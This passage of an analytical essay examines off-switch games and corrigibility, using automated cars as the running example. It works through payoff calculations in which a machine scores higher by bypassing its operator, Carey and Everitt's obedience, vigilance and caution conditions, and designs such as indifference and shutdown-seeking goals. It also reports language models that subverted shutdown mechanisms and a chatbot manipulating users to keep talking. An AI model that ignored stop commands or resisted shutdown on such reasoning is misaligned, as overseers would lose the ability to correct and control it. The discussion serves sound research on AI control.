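If the assistant always asks, the person cannot tell which code it has. She does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average then rises to 7/4, because running old code loses at most 1 and the person can infer from a question that the code is modern. The best policy for the assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the person, even when she is perfectly rational and they share a goal.

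Garber and colleagues show that if either the human or the robot knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the robot ask the human less often. Letting the two communicate in a limited way can have the same effect. In both cases, the new information allows a better division of labour, which may leave more of the decisions to the robot.

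Their general model also lets the value of being off depend on the situation, although it is 0 in the file example, so the model is easy to adapt to a car. Suppose the trip is again worth +10 or −50, and half the time a lorry is close behind. Stopping has a value of −60 when the lorry is there and 0 otherwise. Only the car can see the lorry, but the operator always knows whether the trip is good or bad.

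If the car always defers, the operator stops it on every bad trip, because stopping loses 30 on average and continuing loses 50. Always deferring is therefore worth 9 − 3 = 6. If the car instead drives on whenever the lorry is there and defers only when the road behind is clear, it gets 4 half the time and 9 the other half, for an average of 6.5. By this measure, the car should ignore the operator when the lorry is there, even though she never makes a mistake about what she can see.

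If the car shows her when the lorry is close, she will let a bad trip continue then and stop it when the road is clear. This outcome is also worth 6.5, and the car can defer to her every time. In this example, a warning of traffic behind, shown next to the stop control, would achieve as much as letting the car refuse to stop. But the warning works only if it arrives in time and the car's rear sensors are working properly.

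Garber and colleagues assume that asking the human carries no penalty, that there is only one decision to make and, in their main results, that the human is rational. They also warn against treating their optimal policies as recommendations, because the payoffs may leave out part of what people want.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An operator cannot check whether a car has solved such a game correctly. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, look for conditions on behaviour that would make an off switch beneficial whatever the machine is calculating. They find three:

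- Obedience: the machine shuts down whenever the human asks it to.
- Vigilance: the human asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, continuing is worse than stopping. She may also ask when it is unnecessary.
- Caution: shutting down would do no harm on average.

The machine also must not undermine the human's vigilance. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which could manipulate a user into not ending the conversation.

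The proof starts with the cases where continuing is worse than stopping. In these, the vigilant human says stop and the obedient machine stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The outcome is therefore at least as good on average as if the machine always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is not harmful.

Carey and Everitt added the caution condition because a machine could obey every order and still avoid being switched off by making itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to press the button. A car in the fast lane is indispensable in this sense even without any strategy to avoid shutdown. Stopping it there loses 20, so it fails the caution condition. Obedience and vigilance then guarantee only that the outcome is no worse than always stopping in the lane. This guarantee is weak, because an operator who pressed stop on every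 trip would count as vigilant and would lose 20 each time.

Caution is more useful as a rule for planning the trip. It implies that a machine should avoid situations where it cannot be switched off harmlessly, much as Kröger and Brettin would keep automated cars off roads with nowhere acceptable to stop. No car could meet this condition at every moment, since it has to cross junctions and railway lines, but it could keep the time it spends on them short.

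Carey and Everitt note that switching a system off directly may be dangerous if it is running, say, an electricity network. Ideally, they write, shutting down means that the machine stops influencing the world and responsibly hands control back to the user. For a car, this is closer to a minimal risk manoeuvre than to cutting the power.

### A stop that does not depend on the machine's estimate

Many researchers think a machine should not weigh up a stop command at all. They want it to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction without resisting. Carey and Everitt quote the best-known definition, from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible machine tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It preserves people's ability to shut it down, even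 when it builds other machines.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the part about shutdown more formally. The machine should never block a shutdown the human wants or cause one she does not want, and its preferences about shutdown should be independent of its preferences about the task. The last condition excludes the robot in the off-switch game, whose willingness to be shut down depends on whether it expects the human's decision to improve the result.

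The best argument for this view is that people most need a stop command when the machine's estimate is wrong. Carey and Everitt point out that a machine that defers out of uncertainty may ignore instructions if it starts from inaccurate beliefs, so a confident mistake can disable the control people need to correct it. The Cruise robotaxi, for example, wrongly placed the woman at its side and was not uncertain about her position.

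Carey and Everitt also prove that a machine must always obey shutdown orders if people are to stay in control when their wishes change. A machine that has correctly worked out what its owner wants may stop at all the right moments without being told. But if she changes her mind, or simply wants to be obeyed, only a machine that follows the order itself is sure to respond. If a machine would ever disobey, even in circumstances that never normally arise, there is some situation in which she would be better off with one that always shut down.

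Experiments have also shown resistance to shutdown. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) summarises cases in which some advanced language models occasionally subverted a shutdown mechanism while their tasks were incomplete.

A machine that meets the definition is hard to build. Wängberg and colleagues list three alternatives to uncertainty. The designer can make the machine indifferent to being switched off, keep it ignorant of the possibility, or make it prefer to be off. Carey and Everitt explain that an indifferent machine receives a compensating reward, so it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. But it also has no reason to keep its off switch working.

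Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, examines the most unusual of the three, which gives an AI the primary goal of being turned off. The hope is that a system powerful enough to escape human control would use that power to shut itself down. Conitzer has reservations about what the system might do in the process, such as launching other powerful systems to make sure it stays off. The same difficulty would arise on a smaller scale with a car, which would stop in the nearest lane if its primary goal were to be off.

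The example shows roughly how much strict obedience loses when stopping is dangerous. Suppose the operator is wrong one time in five and a stop is worth −20. If the car's estimate of the odds is accurate, obeying her is worth 1 and driving on is worth 4, so obedience loses 3 each time. Now suppose a damaged sensor has hidden the danger, and the true chance of a bad trip is one in two rather than one in ten. Driving on is then worth −20 and obeying is worth −11, so obedience gains 9.

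On these figures, strict obedience is the better rule if the car's estimate is that badly wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Errors that bad are surely rarer in ordinary driving. But operators do not give stop commands at random, and faulty cars will make up a much larger share of the cars they try to stop. If stopping had no downside, as is roughly true of a factory press, obeying would be better whether or not the sensor was damaged.

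A vehicle can keep much of the benefit of both views if the person decides whether it stops and the machine decides only how, as under the German deactivation rule. The machine's estimate then affects where the vehicle stops and how hard it brakes, but cannot cancel the command. Advocates of corrigibility could reply that the estimate can still override the command in practice, because a car that is still looking for a safe place after ten minutes has in effect not carried it out. The command would need a deadline, after which the car stops wherever it is, and that deadline would have to differ between city streets and tunnels.
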